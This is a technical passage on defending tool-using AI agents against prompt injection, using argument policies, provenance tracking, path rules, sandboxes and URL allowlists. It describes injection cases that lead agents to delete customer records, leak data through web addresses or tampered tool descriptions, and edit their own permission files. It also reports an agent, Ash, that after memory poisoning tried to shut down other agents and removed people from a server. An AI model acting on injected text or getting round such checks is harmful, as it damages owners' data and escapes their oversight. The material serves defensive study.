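### Instructions that arrive during the owner's request

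Suppose the owner asks the support agent to read a supplier's web page and then tidy up the customer database. The host correctly identifies the owner and offers the model `delete_records`. If the page contains an injected instruction to delete every customer, the model may follow it. The owner check will let the call through because it only verifies who started the task, not whose instructions led to the call.

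OpenClaw warns that prompt injection can happen even if only the owner can message the agent, because the agent also reads web pages, emails and attachments. In group chats, under the default settings in OpenClaw's May 2026 guidance, the prompt could also include quoted messages and earlier posts from people who were not allowed to give the agent instructions. Owners could turn on a filter to remove this text.

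Injected text can also affect an agent long after the conversation that introduced it. In one case that Shapira and colleagues describe, a non-owner persuaded Ash to help write rules for its Discord server and save a link to them in its memory. The non-owner could still edit the rules and later added harmful ones. Ash then tried to make other agents shut down and removed people from the server. A check on the current sender would not reveal who had last edited the rules.

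The memo scenarios in SudoBench test this problem directly, since the same user makes the same request and only the memo's author differs. With a source label, the models refused 91% of the requests from unverified authors but carried out only 58% of those from verified ones. To settle these cases, the host would have to track which text led to each call, because looking up the user's permissions would not distinguish them.

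A simpler precaution is to remove the most dangerous tools. OpenClaw recommends denying `gateway` and `cron` to any agent that handles untrusted content, along with the tools for starting and messaging other sessions. This also protects the owner's requests, because the tools are no longer there to misuse. OpenClaw also suggests having a separate agent, with no tools or only read access, summarise untrusted material for the main one, although the summary could repeat an injected instruction.

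The support agent's host could apply the same precaution for part of a task, by withdrawing `delete_records` as soon as the agent reads a web page or a customer's message. The owner would then have to start a new task to delete anything. Withdrawing the tool would block the supplier's injected instruction, but also an ordinary request such as "read this customer's email and delete the duplicate account she mentions".

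## Rules on arguments: permitted values, policies and the origin of data

Withdrawing a tool blocks its proper uses as well as its misuse. An argument constraint lets the agent keep the tool but limits the values it may pass to it. For example, a support agent could still send emails, but only to the customer whose enquiry it is handling.

### Types, values and quantities

Tool definitions already contain a weak check on arguments. The schema for `send_email` requires a string for `to`, so the host can reject a call in which `to` is missing or is a number. An attacker's email address is also a string, so it passes this check. A constraint specifies which strings are acceptable. A schema can express simple constraints, such as a list of permitted values or a maximum, but a tool's developer normally writes one schema for all users and can't know which customer a particular firm is dealing with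 today.

*RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three forms of constraint that a user might state. A value constraint lists the values an argument may take, such as a single recipient. A per-action limit caps a quantity in one call, such as $200 per transfer. A total limit caps a count or a sum over the whole task, such as three emails. The policy below applies all three to the support agent, with invented figures. The host refuses any call that the policy does not cover, so the agent can't use `http_get`.

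| Tool | Permitted values | Maximum per call | Maximum per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| `read_file` | `path` is in the current customer's folder | No limit | 10 files |
| `send_email` | `to` is the address on the open enquiry | 5,000 characters in `body` | 3 emails |
| `delete_records` | Any `filter`, if the owner is asking | 1 record | 3 records |

Suppose the owner asks the agent to remove a duplicate account for a customer named Maria Rossi and to let her know. The model outputs three calls:

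1. `send_email(to="maria@example.com", ...)`. This is the address on the enquiry, and the email is the first of the task. The host runs the call and raises the count to one.
2. `send_email(to="maria@example.org", ...)`. The argument has the right type, but the address is different, so the host refuses.
3. `delete_records(filter="name = Maria Rossi")`. The filter matches four records, because two other customers have the same name. The maximum is one, so the host refuses.

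The third call does not contain the number four, so to apply the rule, the host has to ask the database how many records match before it deletes any. Someone might add a matching record between the count and the deletion, so the database should do both in one transaction and cancel it if the count is too high. The firm could also redesign the tool to take a single record number instead of a filter, so that no call could name more than one record. If the model deleted the wrong records one at a time, the total limit would stop it after three.

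Rules work less well on a tool that accepts free-form commands, because one argument can contain several actions. *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not* (2026) reports on rules that kept a coding agent away from certain files in a research project. Over seven weeks, these rules led to 64 refusals. In 54 of them, the agent had chained several commands in one line, and the host refused the whole line even though only one command broke a rule.

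### Five rules for any agent

Some rules make sense whatever the task. Chinaei (2026), in *Causality Laundering*, describes a monitor that applies five of them before any other check:

1. No string argument may be longer than 10,000 characters.
2. No file argument may match a protected path, such as a folder of login keys.
3. No tool may run more than 100 times in a session.
4. No argument may contain text in a known credential format.
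5. A tool's schema must stay the same as when the agent first called it.

An owner can switch on these five rules without writing anything, but they still allow a lot of damage. If a customer's name and email address take up 40 characters, one email can carry the details of 250 customers, and 100 emails can carry those of 25,000. A `delete_records` call that matches every customer breaks none of the rules. The fifth rule catches a tool whose arguments change after the agent has begun to use it, but not a tool that was malicious from the start. It also doesn't cover the tool's general description, which is separate from the schema and can mislead the model too.

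The monitor derives further limits from the schema. A free-text argument with a name such as `note` or `comment` may have at most 100 characters, and an optional string at most 50. These limits would be more likely to interfere with ordinary work than the first five, since a customer's delivery instructions can exceed 100 characters.

Chinaei tested the monitor on three constructed attacks, chosen to show the value of tracking where data came from. In all three, the harmful final call broke none of the five rules. The tests do not measure how often the rules would stop other attacks or block legitimate calls.

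### A new policy for each task

The recipient rule for the support agent works because the host knows the right address before the task begins. But the proprietor may also use an agent as a personal assistant and ask it to do whatever Anna's latest email requests. The right recipient may then be the bookkeeper on Monday and the courier on Tuesday. A fixed list with only the bookkeeper on it would block Tuesday's task, but a list long enough for every task would let an injected instruction send the firm's accounts to any address on it.

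Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, address this by having a model write a policy for each task. A rule in Progent either allows or forbids a tool, under conditions on its arguments. The conditions can compare numbers, look for a value in a list, match a text pattern or measure the length of a list, and a rule can combine them with "and", "or" and "not". When the agent makes a call, ordinary code carries out the following check:

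1. It selects the rules for that tool.
2. It tries the forbid rules first, and refuses the call if one matches.
3. It then tries the allow rules, and runs the call if one matches.
4. If no rule matches, it refuses the call.

If two rules in a policy conflict, the call is refused, whatever their order. A rule can also specify whether the host responds to a refusal by stopping the agent, asking the user, or returning an error message. By default, Progent sends the model the reason for the refusal and an instruction to continue the task with other tools or arguments.

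The model writes the first policy from the user's request and the list of tools, before the agent has read anything from outside. In one example, a user asks the agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The first policy allows only a search for that email. In the email, Alice asks for a summary of recent messages, posted to the user's account on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent now needs tools for reading email and posting to Slack, so the policy has to allow those too.

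Progent makes such updates in two steps. After each tool call, a model decides whether an update might be necessary, based on the request and the call but not the result. If so, the model reads the result and proposes a new policy. An instruction injected into the result can mislead the model at this step, just as it can mislead the agent.

Progent therefore passes each proposal to an SMT solver, a program that determines whether any values can satisfy a set of logical conditions. The solver looks for a call that the new policy would allow and the current one would refuse. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, the new policy P′ takes effect automatically only when

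A(P′) ⊆ A(P).

Any other update counts as an expansion and needs approval, even if it also removes some permissions. In the example, limiting Slack messages to the user's own account is a narrowing. If a recent message contained an injected request to forward the inbox, allowing `send_email` would be an expansion. The owner can review expansions personally, refuse or accept them all automatically, or set a rule for each tool. In tests on AgentDojo, a benchmark of banking, travel, chat and office tasks with injected instructions, only 6% of updates were expansions.

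On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On ASB, a benchmark with ten types of agent, Progent lowered the success rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents completed about as many tasks with Progent as without it. All the tests used an older model, GPT-4o, both to run the agent and to write the policies.

The solver contributed little to these figures, because Shi and colleagues approved every expansion automatically to simulate a careless user. The low attack rates came from the policies that the model wrote. Even the first policy, without updates, reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo to 2.5%. The rate fell to zero when a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, but the researchers assumed a reviewer with strong security awareness. Refusing all expansions was the safest automatic setting, though it would stop the task in Alice's email at the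 second step.

The researchers also tried three kinds of attack designed to influence the policy updates, but these raised the success rate only slightly. They left out two AgentDojo attacks that persuade a travel agent to choose a different hotel. Progent can't stop such attacks because the task requires permission to book a hotel and either hotel satisfies the rule.

### Limits learned from earlier tasks

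RATION also has a model read the user's request before the agent sees any outside text. The model extracts only constraints the user stated, in the three forms already described. From "email the report to Alice, using at most two messages", the model would produce one permitted recipient and a total of two emails. If the model's output is invalid and a second attempt also fails, RATION runs the task without these constraints. A cautious owner would want to change this behavior.

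RATION adds limits based on records of similar tasks. The agent may use only the tools that appeared in those tasks. RATION also sets thresholds on the number of tool calls, the number of calls that change data or contact someone, and the number of tokens, normally at the 95th percentile of past use. When a call would cross a threshold, the host holds the call, asks the model to reconsider, and multiplies the threshold by 1.5. A threshold of 20 calls would become 30 and then 45, so these thresholds slow an agent that keeps making calls but do not stop it.

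Du and colleagues switched on the controls one group at a time on AgentDyn, a benchmark whose tasks depend on information the agent finds along the way. Permitted values and limits per call reduced the attack success rate from 53.7% to 22.4%. Adding total limits reduced it to 9.1%, the list of tools to 5.9%, and the learned thresholds to 1.4%. Most of the protection therefore came from requirements the user had stated.

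They also compared RATION with 13 other defences, including Progent. The figures below are percentages, and the last three columns show the share of tasks the agent completed when nobody attacked it.

| Benchmark | Successful attacks, no defence | With Progent | With RATION | Tasks completed, no defence | With Progent | With RATION |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 62.5 | 7.1 | 0.0 | 86.0 | 80.9 | 83.6 |
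| ASB | 46.8 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 77.8 | 81.0 | 80.0 |
| AgentDyn | 53.7 | 2.2 | 1.4 | 68.3 | 6.7 | 63.3 |
| DTap | 38.7 | 31.1 | 16.5 | 80.7 | 77.1 | 80.4 |

Progent did much worse in Du and colleagues' tests than in its own paper. On AgentDyn, it blocked nearly all attacks but also nearly all legitimate work. On DTap, which uses an automated attacker instead of fixed templates, it stopped few attacks. Some of the gap may come from the setup, since Du and colleagues used different models, cited an earlier version of the Progent paper, and were testing a rival to their own system, RATION. RATION also had an advantage because its records of "past" work came from other tasks in the same benchmark, while a new agent would have no such records.

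Attackers who knew how RATION worked raised their success rate on DTap's telecom tasks from 6.4% to as much as 15.7%. The two attacks that improved through repeated trials succeeded only by altering tool descriptions, which RATION assumes nobody has tampered with. In one case, an altered description included a false rule that bills should be rounded up. The agent looked up the right customer's bill of $75.89 and told the user it was $80. Every argument was correct, so no argument constraint could have caught this. When Du and colleagues restored the original descriptions before each run, these attacks succeeded only 1.2% of the time.

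### Checking where each value came from

Neither system can determine from an address alone whether it belongs in the task. An address the agent finds in an email may be the one the owner wanted, or it may come from an attacker. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of research on provenance, recommends recording the source of each argument because a legitimate tool can become unsafe when its arguments come from untrusted text.

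Suppose the owner tells an agent, "Summarise this supplier's web page and email the summary to our bookkeeper." The page should determine the body of the email but not its recipient. A check that considers the call as a whole must either refuse every email influenced by the page, which makes the task fail, or allow such emails, in which case an instruction hidden in the page could change the recipient.

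*The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes a monitor called PACT that checks each argument separately. PACT assigns every argument one of six roles, and the role determines how trustworthy the argument's source must be.

| Role | Examples | Default requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Recipient, web address, file path | The user's words or a trusted constant |
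| Command | Shell command, database change | The user's words or a trusted constant, depending on the tool |
| Credential | Password, access key | A trusted constant |
| Content | Email body, summary | External text is acceptable |
| Selector | Record number, search filter | Depends on the tool |
| Control | A setting that permits overwriting | A cautious default |

PACT ranks sources in four levels: constants set by trusted software, the user's words, the output of internal tools, and external text. A value that combines several sources gets the lowest of their levels. Before a call runs, PACT compares each argument's level with the level its role requires and refuses the call if any argument's level is too low. In the example, the bookkeeper's address comes from the owner and the summary comes from the page, so both pass. If the page supplied the address, PACT would refuse the call, even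 if the address looked harmless.

PACT assumes that the user is trustworthy. The person writing to the support agent is a customer, so the host would have to label the message as external and take the recipient from its own record of the enquiry.

PACT made the right decision in all 17 test scenarios when it was given the correct roles and sources. It then had to work these out automatically on AgentDojo, with 97 ordinary tasks and 27 attacks. On the three models the paper describes as strongest, Qwen-max, Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-4o-mini, PACT blocked every attack and the agents completed 38.1% to 46.4% of the tasks. CaMeL, an earlier defence that keeps untrusted text away from the model that plans the task, also blocked every attack, but the agents completed only 28.9% to 30.9% of the tasks. For the other two models, the paper's text and table give different numbers of attacks blocked by PACT.

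PACT has a clear advantage over CaMeL, but only a small one over no defence in this test. Without protection, the three models resisted 24 to 26 of the 27 attacks and completed 46.4% to 59.8% of the tasks. PACT therefore stopped one to three more attacks per model, but lowered task completion by 4 to 13 percentage points. Stronger attacks would better measure its value.

The main difficulty is identifying roles and sources automatically. On 20 real MCP tools, PACT identified 87.1% of roles and 77.4% of sources correctly. Roles are hard to identify because an argument named `query` may be search text in one tool and a database command in another. Sources are harder because the agent often rewrites what it reads. PACT can match an exact copy to its source, but it needs a language model for many other values.

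Mislabelling roles can let attacks through or block legitimate calls, depending on the direction of the mistake. PACT blocked only 40% of attacks when the researchers labelled every target as content, and allowed only 40% of legitimate calls when they labelled all content as targets. When they mislabelled half of all roles at random, PACT still blocked 88% of attacks, with help from some additional general policies.

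An owner with few tools can avoid most role errors by assigning the roles by hand. The support agent's four tools have only five arguments in total. In a week-long trial of PACT with 15 tools, setting up the rules took 75 minutes. PACT then blocked all 13 attacks and none of the 267 legitimate calls, though this is a small sample.

Some attacks remain possible even when every label is correct. An injected instruction might cause the agent to call `delete_records` with a filter made only of trusted constants. It might also cause the agent to include another customer's details in an email to the right person, since PACT allows external text in the body.

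### Mistakes in writing policies

Someone still has to put the owner's wishes into rules. In *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies*, Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy (2026) tested how well a language model can do this by having it translate 372 access rules from ordinary English into Rego, the language of a widely used policy engine. With a single prompt, 15.3% of the policies were correct. Splitting each rule into parts, checking the names in it and running tests raised this to 50.3%.

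A policy passed only if it compiled, satisfied a style checker, allowed a call that it should allow and refused one that it should refuse, so some of the failures were harmless. But the single prompt also mistranslated 62.5% of the prohibitions and dropped the condition from 60% of the rules that depended on ownership. Dropping the condition turns "staff may read the invoices of customers assigned to them" into "staff may read invoices". The faulty policy runs without errors, and nobody notices in daily work because every legitimate call still succeeds. To find the fault, the owner has to try calls that should fail.

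This also limits Progent's solver, which compares each new policy with the previous one and so can't detect that the first policy was too broad. *Aletheia* (2026) looks for excess permissions in the rules of coding agents by running a task with and without a given permission. If the agent completes the task both times, *Aletheia* reports the permission as suspicious. This method requires an automatic test of task completion, which is common in programming but rare in customer service.

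A policy can also go wrong when each rule is correct but the rules combine in an unexpected way. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026), by Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues at IBM, describes authorized attacks on two commercial agent systems. One was an assistant for fixing software bugs, with an allowlist and a denylist for shell commands. When a command matched the allowlist, the assistant skipped the denylist, so the denylist had no effect on commands that matched both. The developers had also built the allowlist from commands common in benchmark tests, and some of these commands could do far more than the developers intended.

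The IBM researchers also reviewed OpenClaw as it stood in February 2026. Its policies can apply to the whole installation, one agent, one session or one tool, and complicated rules determine which takes precedence. They warn that this makes policies hard to understand and that an audit may miss the resulting mistakes. An audit can detect a setting that is always dangerous, but not one that is wrong only because the owner intended something else.

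According to *When Answering Is Administering* (2026), one coding agent decides which rule takes precedence by ranking each rule by its tier number plus a thousandth of its priority. A rule in tier 2 with priority 100 therefore has a rank of 2.1. If the operator's deny rule has this rank, it overrides an allow rule of equal rank, but an allow rule with a rank of 2.2 overrides it. Anyone who adds a deny rule therefore needs to know the rank of every allow rule that covers the same command.

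Progent avoids this within a single policy by always checking forbid rules first. The problem returns when an owner combines a general policy with one for the task, because Progent checks the general policy first and skips the task policy if the general one explicitly allows the call. If the kitchen-equipment firm's general policy allowed every `read_file` call, a task policy that forbade one folder would have no effect.

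Even a correct policy may not be applied to every call. Shaw (2026), in *One Policy, Four Interception Points*, enforced the same rules in the agent's own code, in an MCP gateway, in a web proxy, and in a program that a coding agent runs before each tool call. One rule capped the number of results a search could request at 100. In 1,865 comparisons per run, the four routes gave the same decisions except in five test cases with an extremely large whole number. The coding agent's program could not process this number and never sent these calls to the policy service. Depending on the settings, the host then either refused the call without recording a decision or, by default, did not stop it.

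The original tests missed this fault, and Shaw, who built the system, found it only by generating 1,360 extra test cases. Comparing decisions alone would not catch every such fault. When Shaw removed arguments from requests on their way to the policy service, the decision stayed the same in 97 of 217 cases, and only the recorded request showed that an argument was missing. An owner who enforces one policy in several places should therefore send the same calls through each of them, including some with extreme values, and compare the logs as well as the decisions.

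## Path rules: which files an agent may read or change

The support agent's policy lets `read_file` open only files in the current customer's folder. To apply that rule, the host has to work out which file a path leads to. One file can have several paths, and the same path can lead to a different file a moment later. A host that only compares the path's text with the rule will therefore sometimes open the wrong file.

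### From a path to an open file

Suppose the current customer's folder is `/srv/customers/118` and the model requests `invoices/1182.txt`. A careful host does the following:

1. It joins the requested path to the folder, which gives `/srv/customers/118/invoices/1182.txt`.
2. It resolves the result to one standard form. It works out steps such as `..`, which means "go up one folder", and replaces every link with the place the link leads to.
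3. It compares the standard form with the permitted folder, one folder name at a time.
4. It opens the file, confirms that this is the file it checked, and reads from the open file without looking up the path again.

The table gives harmless examples of what can happen if the host compares paths only as text. The rule in the fourth row is a denylist entry for `/srv/payroll`. The rule in every other row permits paths that begin with `/srv/customers/118`.

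| Difference | Requested path | Why the text passes | What opens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative step | `/srv/customers/118/../204/invoice.txt` | It begins with the permitted text | Customer 204's invoice |
| Link | `/srv/customers/118/latest` | It begins with the permitted text | Whatever the link leads to |
| Shared prefix | `/srv/customers/1187/invoice.txt` | It begins with the same characters | Customer 1187's invoice |
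| Letter case | `/srv/Payroll/june.txt` | It doesn't match `/srv/payroll` | The payroll file, on a disk that ignores case |
| Change after the check | `/srv/customers/118/latest` | The link led to a permitted file during the check | Wherever the link leads now |

A slide from UT Austin shows a similar link, `exports/latest`, inside the permitted folder `/repo`. The link points to `/private/payroll`, so a check on the resolved path rejects it.

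The operating system reads a path from left to right, so `..` after a link means the folder above the link's target. A host that deletes the `..` steps from the text before following links may check one file while the operating system opens another.

Resolving a path doesn't reveal hard links, which are additional names for the same file. A hard link in customer 118's folder could be another name for a file in the payroll folder, and its resolved path would still be in customer 118's folder. The host can refuse files that have more than one name.

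### Faults in a file server and two agents

The MCP project's Filesystem server gives agents access to chosen folders. In July 2025, GitHub Advisory Database's *@modelcontextprotocol/server-filesystem vulnerability allows for path validation bypass via colliding path prefix* (2025) disclosed that the server could open files outside a permitted folder if their paths began with the same characters as the folder's path. The database's *@modelcontextprotocol/server-filesystem allows for path validation bypass via prefix matching and symlink handling* (2025) covers links inside permitted folders that led to files outside them. Both faults have a severity score of 7.3 out of 10, and version 2025.7.1 fixed them.

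Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, protects certain sensitive files from the agent, including `.cursor/mcp.json`, which configures its MCP servers. According to CVE Program's *Cursor IDE* (2025), the check was case-sensitive even on disks that ignore case, so an injected instruction could make the agent change a protected file and then run code on the user's machine. Version 1.7 fixed this, but the protection failed again on Windows disks, which accept several unusual spellings of a path. Version 2.0 fixed that problem, according to cve.yack.one's *CVE-2025-64108*. Checking the file's identity instead of its path would not depend on anyone having thought of every spelling.

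The third example, GitLab's *OpenClaw's TOCTOU symlink race in writeFileWithinRoot could create or truncate files* (2026), describes a timing flaw in an OpenClaw function that was supposed to write only inside one folder. If an attacker redirected a link after the function resolved the path but before it wrote, the function could create or empty a file outside that folder. A day later, GitLab's *OpenClaw* (2026) reported that the code for saving browser output could also write outside its folder. The developers fixed this by making browser output and skill installation use the same path check and verify writes on the opened file.

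OpenClaw's *Secure file operations* describes its shared library for security-sensitive file operations. The library starts from a handle on the permitted folder. A handle is the operating system's reference to an open file or folder, and it stays attached to that file or folder even if someone renames it or redirects a link. When the library reads or returns a file's contents, it checks the identity of the file it has opened. It writes settings to a temporary file alongside the old settings file, then swaps the two in a single step.

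A compiled helper shortens the time in which a path can change. If the helper is missing, the library by default falls back to weaker methods for many operations, but an owner can make it refuse those operations instead. None of these checks stops another program from editing an open file while the agent reads it.

### How allow and deny rules treat links

Claude Code checks both the path that the model requests and the file it resolves to. Let p be the requested path and r(p) the resolved one. If A is the set of paths that an allow rule covers and D the set that a deny rule covers, then, by Anthropic's description:

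- the allow rule applies only if p ∈ A and r(p) ∈ A;
- the deny rule applies if p ∈ D or r(p) ∈ D.

A link inside an allowed project that leads to a folder of login keys therefore fails the allow rule and matches any deny rule on the keys. If the program can't work out where a path leads, for example because two links point to each other, its file tools refuse the operation. When they open an approved file, they also check that its path still leads to the same place.

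The host has to resolve the paths in its rules as well as those in the model's requests. On a Mac, `/etc` is a link to `/private/etc`. Before version 2.1.268, a Claude Code deny rule written for `/etc` did not cover a request that used `/private/etc`.

Owners can also misread the notation. In a Claude Code permission rule, the path `/Users/alice/file` is relative to a folder that depends on which settings file holds the rule, and an absolute path must start with two slashes. In its sandbox settings, an absolute path starts with a single slash. Claude Code also accepts a rule such as `Write(docs/**)` but never matches it against a file, because `Edit` rules cover every tool that changes files. An owner can find such mistakes by asking the agent to open or change a harmless test file that the rule should block.

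### A denylist that its settings outgrew

A host can resolve every path correctly and still have an incomplete list. The clearest example is OpenClaw's owner-only `gateway` tool, which once let the model change the program's settings, except those on a denylist that the developers maintained by hand. The denylist contained configuration paths rather than file paths. A configuration path is an address in a tree of settings. For example, `browser.proxy.port` (an invented path) would lead to one value.

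GitHub Advisory Database's *OpenClaw* (2026) reports that the denylist had missed settings for the sandbox, plugins, login, MCP servers and file protection, among others, so an injected instruction could make the model change them. In version 2026.4.20, the developers extended the denylist. They also blocked changes to protected settings made through an individual agent's overrides or through single entries in a list.

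According to GitHub Advisory Database's *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes* (2026), the program's settings had outgrown even the longer denylist. The model could still change settings that affected the running of commands, network connections, the forwarding of credentials and the operator's own policies, and the changes survived a restart. Version 2026.4.23, which apparently followed three days later, replaced the denylist with an allowlist of a few settings for the prompt, the model and the handling of mentions in chats, and the tool refused changes to any others.

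The advisory rates the fault as high severity even though only the owner could use the tool, because OpenClaw's security model treats the LLM as untrusted.

The same lesson applies to files, because they also grow in number and can have more than one path. Suppose a program has 200 settings, 60 of them dangerous, and a denylist names all 60. The next release adds ten settings, three of them dangerous. The agent can change those three until someone updates the list, and nothing breaks to draw attention to the gap. An allowlist of five harmless settings would block all ten new ones. It might block a useful one too, but somebody would complain, so the mistake would be noticed.

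Similarly, if the kitchen-equipment firm denied `read_file` access only to `/srv/payroll` and `/srv/keys`, the agent could read a `/srv/contracts` folder created next month. A rule that permits only the current customer's folder would block that read. But an allowlist entry for a folder also covers files added later, such as a list of passwords that an employee saves there by mistake. Hosts therefore often permit a folder and deny a few paths inside it, though that inner denylist may not cover new files either.

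### The same file through a shell

A rule on `read_file` does not apply to a shell tool, which can open the same file under the same account. Claude Code's file rules miss scripts that open files themselves. They also miss a search through a whole folder, because the command doesn't include the names of the files it reads. Anthropic says that a deny rule on a shell command covers the form of the command that the model usually writes and "isn't a security boundary around the program".

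Better pattern matching would not make a path rule work on a shell command, because the host would still have to predict every file that the command and any program it starts will open. The owner can either withhold the shell or have the operating system restrict the process's access to files.

In an operating-system sandbox, the host specifies which folders a process may read and write before the process starts. The system then applies those limits whenever that process, or any process it starts, tries to open a file. These limits apply however a program spells the path and whether or not the host recognised the command. The system resolves the path and decides on access in one operation, which leaves much less room for a change between the two steps. Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, both use the built-in Seatbelt on macOS and a tool called bubblewrap on Linux.

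OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes a sandbox that is on by default, limits writing to the current workspace and temporary folders, and blocks commands from accessing the network. Claude Code's sandbox is off by default. When the owner turns it on, commands can write to the working folder, a temporary folder and any folders the owner has added, but they can read almost every file on the computer, including those that hold credentials.

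The owner can narrow this by denying reads of the home folder and then allowing reads of the project folder. The result depends on how the sandbox resolves overlapping rules. In Anthropic's documentation from May 2026, a rule that allowed reading took precedence over one that denied it, so a denied `secrets` folder inside an allowed project would have stayed readable. In the current documentation, the rule with the narrower path applies, so the same settings would block reads of `secrets`. University of Vermont's *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing*, updated in August 2026, still describes the older order of precedence.

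### What a sandbox still permits

When Anthropic introduced its sandbox, it claimed that "even a successful prompt injection is fully isolated". But Anthropic now says in its documentation that sandboxing "is not a complete isolation boundary".

Claude Code can run some commands outside its sandbox. If the sandbox can't start, it runs commands without it by default. When a command fails inside the sandbox, the model may try to rerun it outside, and if an allow rule covers that command, the rerun needs no one's approval. The owner can turn off both behaviours.

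The owner can also exempt specific commands from the sandbox. Docker, a program for managing containers, doesn't work in the sandbox and is usually run this way. Exempt commands have the user's full access. Anthropic warns that if an exemption covers a script in the working folder, the agent can edit the script and then run it without restrictions.

Claude Code's file tools and MCP servers run outside the sandbox. The owner can put them under the same restrictions, without a container or virtual machine, by running all of Claude Code inside Anthropic's separate sandbox runtime.

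Inside the sandbox, a command can still make any change to the files it may write, including overwriting the whole project or adding harmful code that the owner later runs in an ordinary terminal. A sandbox with a fixed list of folders also can't separate customers, because making `/srv/customers` readable makes every customer's folder readable. The support agent's host could start a new process for each enquiry and let it read only that customer's folder, so that a mistake in the path rule would expose nothing else. This would add some delay and complicate the code, but it suits tasks where the host knows the right folder beforehand.

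### Files that hold the agent's own rules

An agent normally needs to write in its working folder, which often contains files that set the agent's limits. If a command can edit those files, it can loosen the limits on the next command. Claude Code's sandbox therefore blocks writes to a long list of files, even if the owner's allow rules cover them. Most of the entries below come from that list.

| Files | Examples | What a harmful change could do |
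|---|---|---|
| Permission settings | Settings files in `.claude`; `.codex` | Grant the agent new permissions |
| Lists of tool servers | `.mcp.json`, `.cursor/mcp.json` | Start a program outside the sandbox |
| Instructions and programs that the host loads | Hooks, skills, custom commands, scheduled tasks | Change the agent's behaviour or run code in later sessions |
| Files that other software runs or obeys | `.git/hooks`, `.git/config`, shell startup files, editor settings | Run code when the owner commits work or opens a terminal |
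| Settings and credentials for the user's account | `~/.claude` | Affect every project, or replace a login |

The support agent's argument policy, owner account ID and standing instructions need similar protection. So do the counters for rate limits and budgets if the host keeps them on disk, because an agent that could edit them could give itself a new allowance.

Protection has to cover files that don't exist yet. SecurityWeek's *Several Vulnerabilities Patched in AI Code Editor Cursor* describes a flaw that let Cursor's agent create a sensitive MCP settings file without asking for approval. Claude Code's sandbox on Linux handles this by putting an empty, read-only file at the protected path while a command runs. According to OpenAI's documentation, Codex protects the `.agents` and `.codex` folders where they exist, so a cautious owner could create both before the first session.

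A list of protected files is a denylist, so its maintainers have to extend it whenever the program starts to load settings or code from a new location. A broader entry needs less upkeep but blocks more work. Codex makes the whole `.git` folder read-only, which should stop ordinary commits inside the sandbox, since a commit writes to that folder. Claude Code blocks only the hooks and configuration inside `.git`, so commits still work.

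A downloaded project may include settings for the agent that a stranger wrote. In interactive sessions, Claude Code ignores the project's allow rules until the user has seen them and chosen to trust the folder. It applies the project's deny rules immediately, since they can only restrict the agent.

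## URL allowlists and the leaking of data

A path rule can keep the support agent inside one customer's folder, but it doesn't control where the agent sends what it reads there. *The Framing Gap* (2026) lists three things that together make exfiltration possible: confidential data in the model's context, text from untrusted sources, and tools that act on the outside world. The software developer Simon Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". The support agent has all three, since it reads invoices, takes messages from strangers and can call `http_get`.

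The attack fails if the agent can't read private data, can't read untrusted content, or can't send data out. The support agent needs customers' data and messages to do its job, so its ability to send data out is the easiest of the three to restrict. Willison finds the same is true of most agents. A URL allowlist restricts web requests. The agent may fetch addresses on listed domains, and the host refuses all others.

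Current models often ignore hostile text. Willison reports on a test that Anthropic commissioned in July 2026, in which none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. The models ran in a mode of Claude Code that has a second model review risky actions. But the attempts covered only 72 scenarios, and an attacker can invent a new one. The leak rate can also depend heavily on how the owner words the instructions. In *The Framing Gap*, a confidentiality rule that covered data "in any form" cut leaks from 31.9% to zero, while a rule that named only particular behaviours left them at 48.8%.

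### How fetching a page sends data

In the address `https://www.courier.example/track?parcel=7731`, the domain is `www.courier.example`, the path is `/track`, and the parcel number is a parameter. To fetch the page, the host sends the path and the parameter to the courier's server, which needs the parcel number. Websites commonly record the addresses that visitors request, according to OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026). An injected instruction could make the model put a customer's phone number in an address on a stranger's server, and the stranger could then read it in the log. The data can also go in the domain name, as an extra label at the front (Microsoft, 2025).

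An agent limited to read requests can still leak data through the URLs it requests. OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, the documentation for the cloud version of Codex, describes a setting that allows only the methods GET, HEAD and OPTIONS. These methods fetch pages or information about them, so the setting blocks ordinary uploads, but every GET request still includes a URL. Google (2026) similarly warns that tools that websites offer to agents in a browser can reveal information about the user, even if the tools are read-only. It advises a website to offer such a tool only to sites with which it would share that information directly.

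Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026), in *Silent Egress*, put a secret in an agent's context and asked it to summarise web pages that contained injected instructions. The agent contacted the attacker's server in 423 of 480 runs (88%), compared with none of 120 runs with ordinary pages. In 95% of the successful attacks, the agent's reply looked harmless, so an owner who read only the replies would have missed them.

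The researchers then tried several defences, with 30 runs for each:

| Defence | Runs in which data left |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Instruction to ignore commands in web content | 66.7% |
| Marks around untrusted text | 100% |
| Both the instruction and the marks | 56.7% |
| Domain allowlist | 0% |

The model was Qwen 2.5 7B, which is small and old, so the other rows don't predict how a current model would behave. The results for the allowlist and Uppala's proxy don't depend on the model. The agent tried to contact the attacker in all 30 runs, and the allowlist blocked every attempt. But the attacker's domain was clearly not on the list, which is the easiest case for an allowlist.

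A denylist of suspicious domain endings and words also stopped every request, but the test address contained one of the listed words, and a real attacker could choose an address without any. No data leaked with filters that searched addresses for words like "password" or for random-looking text either. Those results are hard to interpret, because the keyword filter blocked a request in only 23% of runs and the paper doesn't establish why no data leaked in the others.

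### Checking an address

Suppose the owner permits only `www.courier.example`. Before it fetches a page, a careful host does the following:

1. It splits the address into its parts, using the same code that will make the request.
2. It compares the whole domain name with the allowlist.
3. It looks up the numerical network address that belongs to the name.
4. It refuses if that network address is internal, such as the firm's database server or the agent's own machine.
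5. It connects to the network address it has just checked, without looking up the name again.
6. If the server replies with a redirect, which tells the client to go to another address, the host returns to step 1. It gives up after a few redirects.

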